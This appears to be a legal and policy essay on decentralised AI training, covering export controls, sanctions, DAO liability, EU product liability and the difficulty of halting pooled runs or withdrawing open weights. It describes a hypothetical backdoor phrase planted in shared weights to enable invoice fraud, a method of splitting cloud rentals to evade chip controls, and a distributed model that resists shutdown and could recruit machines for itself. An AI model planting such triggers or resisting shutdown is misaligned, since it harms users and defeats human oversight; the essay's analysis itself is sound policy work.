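The conditions for sending H200s to China are the least obvious problem. Applicants must list remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and the buyer must limit the computing services it offers, including model training. A Chinese contributor that lends licensed chips to a pooled run is arguably offering such a service. The contributor could argue that it has no remote user because the Swiss coordinator never logs in to the machine, but it would be safer to ask BIS before relying on that argument.

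Suppose a Chinese company buys the Swiss coordinator halfway through the run. The customer test then applies. If the nodes are not linked data centres, each remains at 2.4% of the limit or less, and nobody needs a new licence. If they are, the Singaporean owners may need one to continue, because their chips now serve a different kind of customer. American owners who bought their chips in Ohio and keep them there apparently don't need one in either case, because the rule covers only exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country.

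That last point is surprising, since it seems to let a pooled network give a Chinese company access to chips in the United States more easily than to chips in Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not accept this reading. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the aim is to stop companies from avoiding the chip controls through data centres in third countries. That description does not cover computers inside the United States. Americans do face separate restrictions on supporting foreign military intelligence and weapons programmes, and those apply however little computing power is involved.

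### Do chip controls still matter?

Kryś and colleagues think export controls on chips still matter for pooled training, because methods such as DiLoCo reduce the data that machines exchange, not the calculations they perform. Pooled training may even need more chips. Epoch AI estimated that eight nodes need 1.5 times as much compute as a single site to reach the same quality. Kryś and colleagues add that the largest companies can adopt any method that works, so those with the most chips should stay ahead. The best chips are also too expensive for most people, partly because of their very fast memory, which often makes up nearly half the cost.

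This is right about how many chips a country's developers need, but enforcing an export control also requires knowing where the chips are and whom they serve. Ansari points out that the American controls rest on the assumption that somebody can check how buyers use chips after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and prevent restricted companies from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. The controls provide none of these abilities. Location checks may eventually help with diversion, but not with the other problems.

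BIS's new rule covers renting, but low-communication training offers a way round it. A Chinese company could rent 333 B200s from each of ten unrelated cloud firms outside the United States, with each firm supplying just under 12 million TPP, and use DiLoCo to train one model across all ten sites. If the chips were as productive as those used for Covenant-72B, they would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The rent would be about $50 million.

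BIS could argue that the company's software had linked the ten data centres. But Morrison Foerster's advice on linked data centres is for firms with several sites of their own, and a supplier that sees only its own share of the work may not know that the other nine exist. The EAR also forbid anyone from acting with the intent to evade them, so deliberately splitting the order would be illegal, though someone would still have to notice it. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, a Wiley alert on guidance from May 2025, describes extra checks on data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips. That is about 1,000 nodes of eight H100s, so the checks would not cover a small data centre that supplied only one of the ten shares.

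The controls still work for the largest training runs. By the same arithmetic, a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would need nearly 800 such suppliers for 100 days. Finding that many would be hard, and keeping the arrangement secret would be very hard. Kryś and colleagues are therefore persuasive about the frontier. Well below it, a patient company could assemble enough scattered chips to train a capable model, so the case for the controls depends on whether being a year or two behind the frontier is a serious handicap.

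Chip controls also do not restrict who can obtain a finished model with open weights. If a Swiss coordinator publishes one, a Chinese company can download it on the same day as everyone else. Hardware controls can affect who makes such a model and how soon, but a government that wanted to restrict who receives it would have to control publication, which the United States has so far chosen not to do.

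### Sanctions and paid contributors

Sanctions depend on who is involved, so even a contribution from an old gaming card can violate them. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, keeps a list of people and organisations that Americans may not deal with and whose property they must freeze. Separate programmes forbid most business with countries such as Iran and North Korea. OFAC can impose civil fines even on people who did not know they were dealing with someone on the list.

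A permissionless network that pays in tokens would find it hard to comply with sanctions, because its software pays whoever scores well and a blockchain identifier does not reveal whether its owner is in a sanctioned country such as Iran. An American coordinator or validator that directs payments to someone there could be liable. Volunteer networks do not pay participants, but an American organiser may still run into sanctions by providing a service to a sanctioned participant.

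Federal law exempts trade in "informational materials", and finished weights on a public site might qualify. But OFAC does not extend the exemption to works that do not yet exist when the parties make their deal, so paying someone in Iran to help train a model would probably not be exempt. Nobody appears to have tested either point in court for AI models.

Organisers can reduce the risk by checking identities before they pay, blocking internet addresses from embargoed countries and refusing wallets on OFAC's list. A determined person can easily evade the last two. Identity checks work better, but the network would no longer be permissionless.

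### The Tornado Cash cases

The closest precedent for sanctions on a network that claims no owner is Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) that let people hide where their cryptocurrency came from. Users deposit coins in a common pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, so an outsider cannot easily connect the withdrawal to the deposit. OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers.

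Six Tornado Cash users sued in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. They lost in the district court, but the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them on 26 November 2024. The law OFAC relied on lets it block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The judges reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that ownership includes the ability to keep others from using it. Tornado Cash's developers gave up that ability in 2020, when more than 1,000 volunteers took part in a procedure that permanently removed anyone's power to change or delete the main contracts.

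The Treasury also argued that the smart contracts were property because its regulations include "contracts" and "services" in the definition. The court held that an immutable program is not an agreement between two parties, and that it is a tool for providing a service rather than the service itself. The judges acknowledged that criminals would benefit from such software but said that Congress would have to change the law. Their ruling does not protect smart contracts that somebody can still alter.

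OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025 and then argued that the lawsuit was moot. In April, the district court still held the designation unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it again.

The criminal case against Roman Storm, one of the developers, concerned his conduct rather than who owned the code. Prosecutors in New York charged him with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. They emphasised that he and his partners still controlled things such as the website most people used to access the contracts, and that they hoped to profit from a related token. Storm's lawyers replied that he could not stop criminals from using immutable software.

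On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm on the money-transmitting charge, which carries a maximum of five years in prison, and could not agree on the other two. He asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him that October on the undecided charges. Later rulings could change what the case means for other developers. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime.

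### How far the reasoning carries over

The Fifth Circuit's reasoning in *Van Loon* would do little to protect a training network like Bittensor. The Opentensor Foundation holds the keys that change the blockchain's software, and validators can exclude a node from training. Tornado Cash's developers had given up these powers. A court that followed *Van Loon* could find that someone owns, or at least controls, the upgradeable code. Courts outside Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi need not follow it.

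A pooled training run also needs contributors to keep machines on, validators to score updates and somebody to fix faults, whereas a mixer can operate for years after its authors leave. This labour looks much more like a service than Tornado Cash's contracts did. The coordinator's bank account, the foundation's coins and the contributors' servers are ordinary property, whatever a court decides about the code.

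If OFAC listed a foreign coordinator because it was training a model for a sanctioned army, Americans would have to stop sending it updates, American exchanges would have to freeze any of its coins they held, and hosting companies could no longer serve it. The coordinator would probably lose its American contributors within days, even if it owned no chips. BIS's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, would achieve much less, because the coordinator does not need to import anything.

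OFAC would find it harder to sanction a network without a coordinator. Before it could list individual wallets, it would have to show that the people behind the network formed an organisation, or find a sanctionable person with an interest in the network's assets. *Van Loon* did not settle when a loose group of developers and token holders counts as an organisation, and courts have faced the same question in lawsuits over DAOs.

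Storm's conviction is a limited guide to pooled training runs because it concerned moving other people's money, which a coordinator that pays its own contributors is not obviously doing. The sanctions charge is closer to a pooled run, but the jury did not decide it. Prosecutors would also have to prove intent, which would be difficult if an organiser had merely failed to notice a North Korean contributor, but easier if somebody had warned the organiser and the payments had continued. An organiser like Covenant AI, which chose the data and changed the settings during training, could not credibly say that the software was beyond its control.

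The published model is the part of a pooled run that most resembles Tornado Cash's contracts. Once people have copied the weights, the developer cannot change those copies or stop anyone from using them, even if it still holds rights under the licence. OFAC could sanction the developer and forbid Americans to pay it, but the copies would still work.

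## Assigning liability when the model causes harm

Sanctions and fines can punish the people behind a pooled run, but they do not compensate anyone the model has harmed. Victims have to sue for damages, and winning is of little use unless the defendant can pay.

Suppose a small company directs a training run like Covenant-72B's. It pays 70 contributors in tokens, publishes the weights under an open licence and charges nothing for them. A start-up then uses the model to build a service that checks and pays its customers' invoices. The service approves any invoice containing a certain odd phrase, and criminals use the phrase to steal $20 million from customers in California and Germany. Investigators find the same weakness in the published weights, so the start-up did not introduce it.

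### The possible defendants

In California, the customers would probably sue for negligence. They would have to prove that a defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their loss. Their lawyers would also consider how much money each defendant has and what it could have done to prevent the loss.

| Possible defendant | Duty to the customers | Link to the loss | Control | Ability to pay |
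|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up that ran the service | Clear | Sent the payments | Could have capped payments and tested the model | Limited, unless insured |
| Coordinator | Doubtful | Released the flawed model | Chose the code and data, could have tested the result | Probably a few million dollars |
| Protocol developers | Weak | Remote, unless their scoring software let the flaw in | Could change the scoring and payment rules | Good if a foundation holds many coins |
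| Validators | Weak | May have accepted a harmful update | Could reject updates | Varies, though they hold staked coins |
| Contributors | Weak, except for a saboteur | One may have planted the flaw | Their own updates only | Mostly modest |
| Token holders | None, unless they are partners | None directly | Depends on their votes | Good for a few large holders |
| Host of the weights | Weak | Supplied the file | Could remove its copy | Often good |

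The start-up is the obvious defendant, because the customers trusted it with their money and it could have required a person to approve large payments. But it is probably a limited company, so if it goes bankrupt, its owners lose only what they invested, and the customers get a share of whatever is left.

A claim against the coordinator faces a more basic obstacle, because Californian courts rarely compensate people for negligence that cost them only money, without injury or property damage. The main exception is when the two sides have a "special relationship". *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a ruling by the US District Court for the Southern District of California, lists six considerations for deciding whether one exists: whether the transaction was meant to affect the claimant, how foreseeable the harm was, how certain it is that the claimant was harmed, how closely the defendant's conduct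 was connected to the harm, how blameworthy that conduct was, and whether liability would help prevent future harm.

The claimants in that case had put money into the defendants' own trading platform, which had promised they need not worry about hackers. In the invoice case, the customers dealt only with the start-up and may never have heard of the coordinator. Their loss is certain. The coordinator could also have foreseen that a hidden weakness might survive training, since Gauntlet's designers conceded as much about their own scoring system. But a court would probably still hesitate to make the publisher of a free model liable to everyone who uses a service built on it.

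The start-up could try to recover its losses from the coordinator, but open licences usually disclaim liability. The customers never accepted the licence, so it should not stop them from suing. In *Sarcuni*, the terms of use did not bind even the platform's own users, because the only link to the terms was in small print at the bottom of the homepage.

Investigators would find it very hard to show which contributor was responsible. A run like Covenant-72B's combines about 105,000 accepted updates, and the weakness could have come from one of them, from several together or from the coordinator's training text. Investigators would need copies of the model saved throughout the run and the updates themselves, which contributors kept in their own storage accounts and could delete. A saboteur would be liable if the customers found one, but someone who plants a weakness for criminals to exploit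 is unlikely to leave a name or any assets that customers could claim.

A validator that ignored warning signs would be more exposed to liability than one that only ran the standard software. The host has the best defence, because American law protects websites from many claims about what their users post. It is unclear, however, whether that protection covers model weights.

Since most of these claims are weak, the customers' lawyers would try to argue that the whole network is one business. Everyone in it might then have to pay for the coordinator's negligence.

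### Three cases about DAOs

Federal courts in California have considered this approach in three cases about DAOs, groups whose members vote with tokens. Two of them concern bZx, later renamed Ooki, a platform where people borrowed cryptocurrency to bet on prices. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded it and ran it through a company until August 2021, when they handed control to the holders of its token. Kistner said on a public call that regulators could do little about the platform "because we've given it all to the community".

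The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, sued the DAO itself for running an unregistered trading platform. It delivered the court papers through the DAO's online chat box and forum, according to Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024). Nobody appeared in the DAO's defence. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* explains that members feared personal liability if they did.

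In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), Judge William Orrick of the Northern District of California entered a default judgment for the CFTC. The law applies to any "person", which includes associations, and he found that the DAO was an unincorporated association. He fined it $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and ordered its website removed. The order also covers companies that provide web hosting or domain names, according to a CFTC statement (2023).

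This is the only final judgment of the three, and it has limited value as a precedent. The judge assumed that the CFTC's factual allegations were true because no defendant contested them. He also ordered the DAO to pay, not its individual token holders.

*Sarcuni* arose from a theft in November 2021. A bZx developer opened an infected Word document, and a hacker used the developer's passwords to steal about $55 million from the platform. Nineteen users who had lost a total of $1.7 million sued for negligence. In March 2023, Judge Larry Burns ruled that they had plausibly alleged that everyone who held the platform's token was a partner and that each partner would be liable for the whole loss. He let the case proceed against Kistner and two investment firms, although both firms denied holding the tokens. He dismissed the claims against two of the founders' companies because the complaint did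 not show that they had held tokens or helped manage the DAO.

The third case, *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), also from the Northern District of California, concerns a service that pools people's cryptocurrency and earns fees on it. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of its tokens, sold them at a loss, and sued, claiming that Lido should have registered them as securities. A company appearing on Lido's behalf argued that Lido was only software. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument because, according to the complaint, Lido had a treasury, made decisions by vote and had hired more than 70 people.

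Samuels defined the partners more narrowly than the bZx users had, as only those able to take a meaningful part in running the business, and Judge Chhabria allowed him to pursue that theory. Three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, therefore stayed in the case. Chhabria dismissed the claim against a fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint showed little more than that it had bought tokens. He added that evidence might eventually show a partnership as small as the three founders or as large as every token holder.

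*Sarcuni* and *Samuels* are both rulings on motions to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's facts are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. The judges therefore found only that the defendants could be partners. Bloomberg Government's *Sue Or Be Sued* points out that no court had yet decided, after weighing evidence, that a DAO can be sued.

The *Samuels* ruling alarmed the cryptocurrency industry. According to Qureshi's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable For Lido DAO's Actions*, a lawyer for Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm warned that even a forum post might make someone liable. DL News reported the view that the reaction was overblown. The treatment of Robot Ventures supports that view, since the firm had bought tokens and still got out of the case. But under the theory that Burns accepted, holding a single token could be enough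 to make someone liable.

The DeFi Education Fund, an industry group, argues that DAOs are "not ordinary business entities" and that token holders often have no common aim. It concedes that the courts have unanimously disagreed. Its argument would be stronger for someone who bought a few tokens to speculate than for contributors who spend months training one model together.

### How a small contributor could owe the whole loss

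Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, even if they never meant to. Each partner is jointly and severally liable for the partnership's debts, so a creditor may collect the full amount from any one of them, but must generally try the partnership's assets first.

If all 70 contributors in the invoice case were partners and the network had no assets, an equal share of the $20 million would be about $286,000. The customers could instead demand the full amount from a single contributor with a house and savings. She could then sue the other 69 for their shares. If she could find only nine who could pay, each of the ten would owe $2 million. For comparison, renting the chips whose updates entered Covenant-72B would have cost an average of about $26,000 per contributor.

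Where the contributors live also affects who pays. Burns dismissed the claim against Bean, one of bZx's founders, because Bean had too little connection with California, even though he was plausibly a partner. A California court could also lack jurisdiction over contributors in Germany or Brazil, and the contributors within its jurisdiction might then have to pay everyone's share.

Californian law generally does not make new partners personally liable for debts that the partnership incurred before they joined, and Chhabria noted in *Samuels* that this might limit some defendants' liability. The rule qualifies law professor Eric Goldman's warning, in his blog post *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, that someone who buys tokens in an organisation with old liabilities could face "potentially limitless exposure".

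The law presumes that a contributor who receives a share of a business's profits is a partner, unless the money is pay for services. A contributor who sells their tokens every week therefore looks like a contractor, while one who keeps them and votes on the network's plans looks more like an owner. Bittensor's coin holders have no vote on the blockchain, which makes them harder to treat as partners. Large holders in a single subnet are easier to treat as partners, now that they can combine to replace its owner.

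The network that Long proposes would face the greatest risk of partnership liability, because its members would supply the machines, run the network together and share its income. Burns looked for much the same features in *Sarcuni*: a right to take part in management, shared profits and losses, and contributions of money, property or services. Volunteers who give their model away face less risk, because a partnership requires a business for profit.

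Contributors therefore face less liability risk in a training run that one company openly controls than in one they govern together. Those who want shared control have a strong reason to form a legal entity first.

### Legal wrappers

A legal wrapper is an entity, such as a company, that a DAO sets up so that creditors can claim against the entity instead of the DAO's members. JD Supra's *DAO or Dare* mentions Wyoming's law on limited liability companies for DAOs and Utah's DAO Act. In July 2024, Wyoming added another option, the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association.

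This association can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Its members are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. It must have at least 100 members, so the 70 contributors in the invoice case would have to recruit others, such as token holders, to form one. It may run a business and pay reasonable amounts for work but may not distribute profits to its members. This structure suits a network that pays for training and gives the model away. A network like Long's, whose members expect a share of the income, would do better as a limited liability company.

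In return for limited liability, claimants get a single defendant that undeniably exists in law and can hold the network's money, so they no longer have to prove who the partners were. A limited liability company must also keep an agent in Wyoming to receive court papers, though the nonprofit association need not.

Neither form guarantees that there will be money to pay a claim. Wyoming does not require a minimum reserve or liability insurance, so an association that owed the full $20 million and had $3 million would pay 15 cents on the dollar. Members also remain liable for their own wrongdoing, so either form would protect the honest contributors but not the saboteur. The entity must exist before the harm occurs, and the people who most want to avoid regulators are the least likely to set one up.

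### The EU's new product liability rules

The German customers might hope for more from the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, though the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. It covers only products placed on the market after that date, which excludes the original release of Covenant-72B, but it could apply to a new service built on the model.

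Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. Its preamble, as published by the legal database Lexaris, treats software developers as manufacturers, expressly including providers of AI systems. Information and "mere source code" are not products. Model weights largely determine what the service does, so a court could treat them as a defective component of it. A coordinator could argue that the weights are only numbers, and therefore information, but that argument seems weak for the same reason.

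Customers still could not recover the stolen money under the directive, because it excludes purely financial loss. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for work, and only individuals can claim. If the faulty service had also wiped customers' private files, they could seek compensation for those files, but they would have to rely on other law to recover the money.

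To claim for the lost files, the customers would only have to show that the product was defective, not which of the 105,000 updates was harmful. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

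The start-up would be liable as the manufacturer of the service. The coordinator might not be, because the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to a passage of the preamble quoted by Sebrechts, a researcher at Ghent University, a manufacturer that builds non-commercial free software into a product it sells can be liable for defects in that software, but the software's original maker cannot.

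It is unclear whether token payments make a model's release commercial. The closest guide is the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products. Prighter's *Recital 18* reproduces a passage under which supplying free software is not a commercial activity if the maker does not monetise it. OpenForum Europe (2023), a group that promotes open-source software, quotes a related clarification that how a developer financed the work should not determine whether supplying it is commercial. By that reasoning, paying 70 people to train a model does not make its free release commercial.

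The same law also supports the opposite argument. *Free and Open in the Latest Draft of the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) quotes a passage from the December 2023 draft under which an intention to monetise can be enough to make a release commercial, for example if the maker offers a platform through which it sells other services. A coordinator that keeps many tokens and expects the release to raise their price has a similar motive, even though no user pays for the model. The most sensible reading is that contributors' pay does not count but the coordinator's expected gain might. No court has yet decided the question for AI models.

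If the release was commercial and the coordinator is outside the EU, claimants can also sue whoever imported the product or represents the manufacturer in the EU. A model that people download from an American website may have no importer. The representative that some providers must appoint under the AI Act might count as the manufacturer's representative, because the directive covers anyone with a manufacturer's written mandate to carry out specified tasks. A firm that took on the role for a modest fee could then owe compensation for harm caused by the model's defects, so it would probably ask for insurance or a large deposit first.

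In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over someone's fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so the German customers depend on national law. German courts, like Californian ones, generally do not compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness unless the two sides had a contract, so the customers' best claim is against the start-up.

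### American bills and lawsuits

Congress has not passed a law on AI developers' liability. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people harmed by an AI system bring a federal product-liability claim against its developer. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it.

The lawsuit most relevant to the invoice case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother blamed a company's chatbot for her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her pursue product-liability claims, including one against Google as the alleged maker of a component, the underlying language model. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no verdict. The ruling suggests that victims may be able to sue a model's developer over harm caused by another company's service. But Google allegedly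 had a close relationship with the chatbot company, while the publisher of an open model may not know who is using it.

### Ways to compensate victims

Legislators could make every business that sells a service liable for harm caused by the model inside it, including financial loss. Victims would know whom to sue, and the business would have a good reason to limit what the model can do without human approval. The main objection is that a start-up can hardly find a hidden weakness that the model's own developers missed. Small companies might also abandon open models and buy access from large developers that promise to cover such claims. Even so, the start-up in the invoice case was the only party that knew how much money the service could move, and it could have protected its customers by limiting daily payments, even if no one had found the flaw.

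A bankrupt business may be unable to pay for the harm it is liable for, which is the argument for mandatory insurance. Many countries require it of drivers. An insurer could also charge less to a company that caps payments or tests its model thoroughly. But insurers have few past claims to base prices on, and one flaw could affect every service built on the same model. Car accidents mostly happen independently, so premiums from careful drivers pay for the few who crash. If the same hidden phrase caused 100 services to lose $20 million each, the insurers would owe $2 billion at once, so they would probably set low limits on what each policy pays.

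It would also be difficult to require the network itself to carry insurance, since an anonymous coordinator can ignore the rule. A compensation fund could instead take a share of the network's new tokens before anyone receives them. The EU directive similarly lets member states use national schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate victims of defective products when nobody is liable or those liable cannot pay.

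A 5% levy on all new Bittensor coins would raise about $18 million a year at the April 2026 price, nearly enough to cover the invoice case. A levy on a single run would raise far too little. Renting chips to do the accepted work in a run like Covenant-72B would cost about $1.8 million. If contributors were paid that much in total, a 5% levy on their pay would raise $90,000. The fund would therefore have to cover a whole network, so levies on careful projects would help pay for harm caused by careless ones.

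The main objection to such a fund is that it might lose its value just when victims need it. A disaster that damages a network's reputation also reduces the price of its token. Bittensor's coin fell sharply over the Covenant AI dispute, even though nobody alleged that a model had caused harm. When the bZx DAO tried to compensate users in tokens, the claimants in *Sarcuni* alleged that full repayment would take thousands of years.

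The fund could avoid this by converting its tokens into dollars as it received them. A coordinator could also deposit a bond in dollars before releasing a model, though a large bond would exclude hobbyists and universities. In either case, an independent party would have to hold the money and decide claims, because token holders would have a financial interest in rejecting them. Whoever held the network's upgrade keys could switch off the levy, so the fund would work only if a court or regulator could stop them from doing so.

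## Halting a run or withdrawing a model

Compensation only helps people after a model has harmed them. An authority that considers a model dangerous will want to stop its training or take it out of use before it harms anyone.

If one company holds a model's weights, it can withdraw the model within a day. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models from the AI company Anthropic. The next day, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that Anthropic was disabling both for all its customers. According to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, enabling the model to find software flaws and possibly exploit them. The government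 lifted the restrictions within three weeks, and Anthropic made Fable 5 widely available again. Officials can more easily justify acting on early evidence when they can reverse the order.

An order to halt training or withdraw a pooled model may achieve a lot or almost nothing, depending on whether training has finished and who holds the weights.

| Who receives the order | Run in progress | Finished model with open weights | Finished model served in pieces |
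|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Stops supplying data, settings and admissions | Stops updates and warns users | Admits no new nodes and switches off its own |
| Code host | Removes the software, which slows newcomers | Little effect | Removes the software, which slows newcomers |
| Token exchange | Stops trading the coin, which reduces contributors' pay | Little effect | Stops trading the coin, which reduces members' income |
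| Cloud provider | Closes storage accounts and rented nodes | Stops running large services built on the model | Closes rented nodes |
| Weight host | Removes saved copies | Removes the official copy | Has nothing to remove, unless somebody saved every piece |
| **What would remain** | Copies on contributors' machines, and the code | Every downloaded copy | Privately owned and foreign nodes, perhaps enough to run the model |

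### Training still under way

Pluralis could have stopped Pluralis-8B almost at once. The company ran the model's first stage on 8 of its own machines and the last on 16, and no text could pass through the model without those machines. Avraham and colleagues also describe a way to exclude individual contributors. The gatekeeper server gave each node a short-lived credential, and nodes did not communicate with any machine that lacked one, so Pluralis only had to stop renewing a contributor's credential.

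Pluralis has since removed one of the central components, the trainers that passed work between nodes. According to its *What is Agora?*, nodes passed work directly to one another in Pluralis-13B, a test run in September 2026. If contributors could also run the first and last stages, an authority would lose its easiest way to stop such a run.

Covenant-72B's training run had several points of control. Losing Covenant AI, the validators or Cloudflare's storage would have interrupted the run, though contributors might have found replacements, as Steeves did when he restarted the subnet after Covenant AI left. An order to stop trading Bittensor's coin might have had a more lasting effect, because few people would keep renting eight B200s for coins they could not sell. Ansari warns that peer-to-peer training leaves a regulator no single point of control to target, which would be true of a network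 with no coordinator.

Whatever a run has already produced remains after the run is stopped. An order to stop the Covenant-72B run halfway through would have left about 20 copies of a half-trained model on contributors' machines. Pluralis saved copies of its model's stages in cloud storage every 500 steps, and an authority could have ordered Pluralis to delete them or keep them as evidence.

### Weights that anyone can download

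Hugging Face could remove its copy of Covenant-72B's published weights, but not the copies that people have already downloaded. At 16 bits per weight, they take up about 145 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* reports that when Covenant AI left Bittensor, the co-founder of another project on the network said "the genie is out of the bottle" about decentralised training, though the phrase fits the published weights better.

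Barnett considers the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. If the developer shared the weights with only a small group, authorities might still prevent further copying, but they could not verify that they had succeeded. Even a developer that had deleted every copy could not prove it.

Kryś and colleagues see more room for intervention. They argue that although anyone can download open weights, running a model on a large scale takes specialised chips that most people cannot afford and that are usually in data centres. An authority can therefore act against those data centres. But Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on just a few.

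The harm determines which point matters more. A company that offers a chatbot to millions of people needs a data centre, and its cloud provider will probably obey an order. A criminal looking for a flaw in one bank's software may need only one copy of the model. Covenant-72B's weights, rounded to 4 bits each, take up about 36 gigabytes, which two high-end gaming graphics cards can hold.

Volunteers can also run a large open model together. Long cites Petals, a network that ran a 70-billion-weight model at up to six tokens per second, roughly as fast as people read. That is fast enough for a conversation but slow for a program that must process thousands of files. Kryś and colleagues accept that a true peer-to-peer network might run models with no obvious place to intervene.

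### The no-off problem

In Long's proposed network, several machines would hold each piece of the model, and nobody could switch the model off alone. It would keep running as long as the remaining machines together held every piece. Members would lose income by leaving, and a profitable model would attract newcomers to replace those who left. Long adds that a model capable of influencing people could keep recruiting machines for itself.

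Suppose a model has 20 parts and five independent nodes hold each part, so the network has 100 nodes. If each node leaves with probability q, a part disappears only when all five of its nodes leave, which has probability q^5. The model survives if every part does:

chance of survival = (1 − q^5)^20

If a random half of the nodes leave, the model has a 53% chance of surviving. If 80% leave, the chance is only 0.04%. If 20 nodes held a copy of each part instead of five, the model would have a 79% chance of surviving the loss of 80% of its nodes.

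The formula assumes that nobody joins or returns. If newcomers replaced a quarter of the departing nodes before any part disappeared, an 80% exit would amount to a 60% loss, and the chance of survival would rise from 0.04% to 20%. Pluralis-8B had plenty of potential replacements, since it had room for only 60 contributors at a time and requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, 404 of which never got in. When many contributors left at once about two-thirds of the way through, training recovered without intervention.

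Owners who leave may also keep their part of the model on disk and reconnect later. If the network regularly changed its weights, as Long and colleagues propose, an old copy would soon become incompatible with the other parts. Once every node holding a part had left, probably only the last to leave could restore it.

Uneven ownership can make the model much easier or much harder to stop. A company that runs all five copies of one part can stop the whole model by itself. But if one owner keeps running a copy of every part, the model survives even if the other 80 nodes leave. Nodes may also leave together, for example because their operators rent from the same cloud company or because the token has lost its value.

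In the example, an authority needs only five of the 100 nodes, provided it knows which five hold the same part. Long therefore overstates the difficulty in writing that all participants would have to withdraw within a short time. Long and colleagues' design would hide which nodes hold the same part by assigning nodes at random without revealing their stage. In Pluralis-8B, however, each node announced its stage so that others could find it.

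Many nodes may also be easier to reach than the phrase "consumer graphics cards" suggests. Half the contributors' machines in the Pluralis-8B run had more than about 500 gigabytes of ordinary memory, many times as much as a typical home computer. Pluralis says its runs include machines from major cloud providers and smaller rental firms. Orders to those companies might therefore take a large share of a network offline without anyone having to find contributors at home.

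Long suggests sabotage as an emergency measure while a model is in training. Outsiders could repeatedly join the run and submit bad updates, at great expense, until the model was ruined. This would work only if the network checked just a sample of the work and punished cheats afterwards. It would fail if the network could easily catch nearly every bad update, so better protection against criminals would also protect a dangerous run from the authorities. Long thinks physically disrupting communications might then be the only option. Barnett cites a RAND report on more extreme measures, such as electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet, against an AI system that spreads by itself, and notes that even these might fail.

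The no-off problem so far applies only to a design, because Long and colleagues have tested their protected models only in simulations on a single machine. They warn that their method would prevent outsiders from inspecting or disabling the weights, and could help people run harmful services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis". They suggest that a diverse group of participants should monitor the model, enforce rules on its use and publish measurements. Those participants would need an income that did not depend on the model's sales, because otherwise enforcing the rules could reduce their own earnings.

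### Long's case for lower overall risk

Long still expects pooled training to reduce the overall risk from advanced AI, compared with a future in which a few companies control the models everyone depends on. If most students had an AI tutor built on one of those models, for instance, its owner could influence how a generation understood the world, and outsiders would not know how the company had trained the model.

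His first premise is that a pooled network's design and data are public, which he says removes the risk of hidden or undetected dangerous behaviour. Pluralis-8B supports the claim about openness, since the company named its training text and published a detailed account of its methods. But publishing the design and data does not show what a malicious contributor put into an update, and developers cannot reliably predict a model's behaviour from that information. Outsiders would have to test the model, which Long's protected weights would make harder.

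The second premise is shared control, but existing networks provide little of it. One foundation holds Bittensor's upgrade keys, and Pluralis decided who could join its run. Fortune (2025) reports that Pluralis raised $7.6 million by selling equity along with a warrant for a cryptocurrency, if it ever launches one. Kryś and colleagues estimate that six start-ups in the field, including Pluralis, had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. A company with investors can still hand control to its contributors, but the contributors will have to share the proceeds with the investors, who will expect a return.

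Long also expects developers to race less. He argues that if a pooled network could gather more compute than any company, companies would do better to join it than to compete. No pooled network comes close to having that much compute. Pooled projects also compete with one another, as Bittensor's subnets do for new coins. If a network approached the frontier, the leading companies might respond by moving faster.

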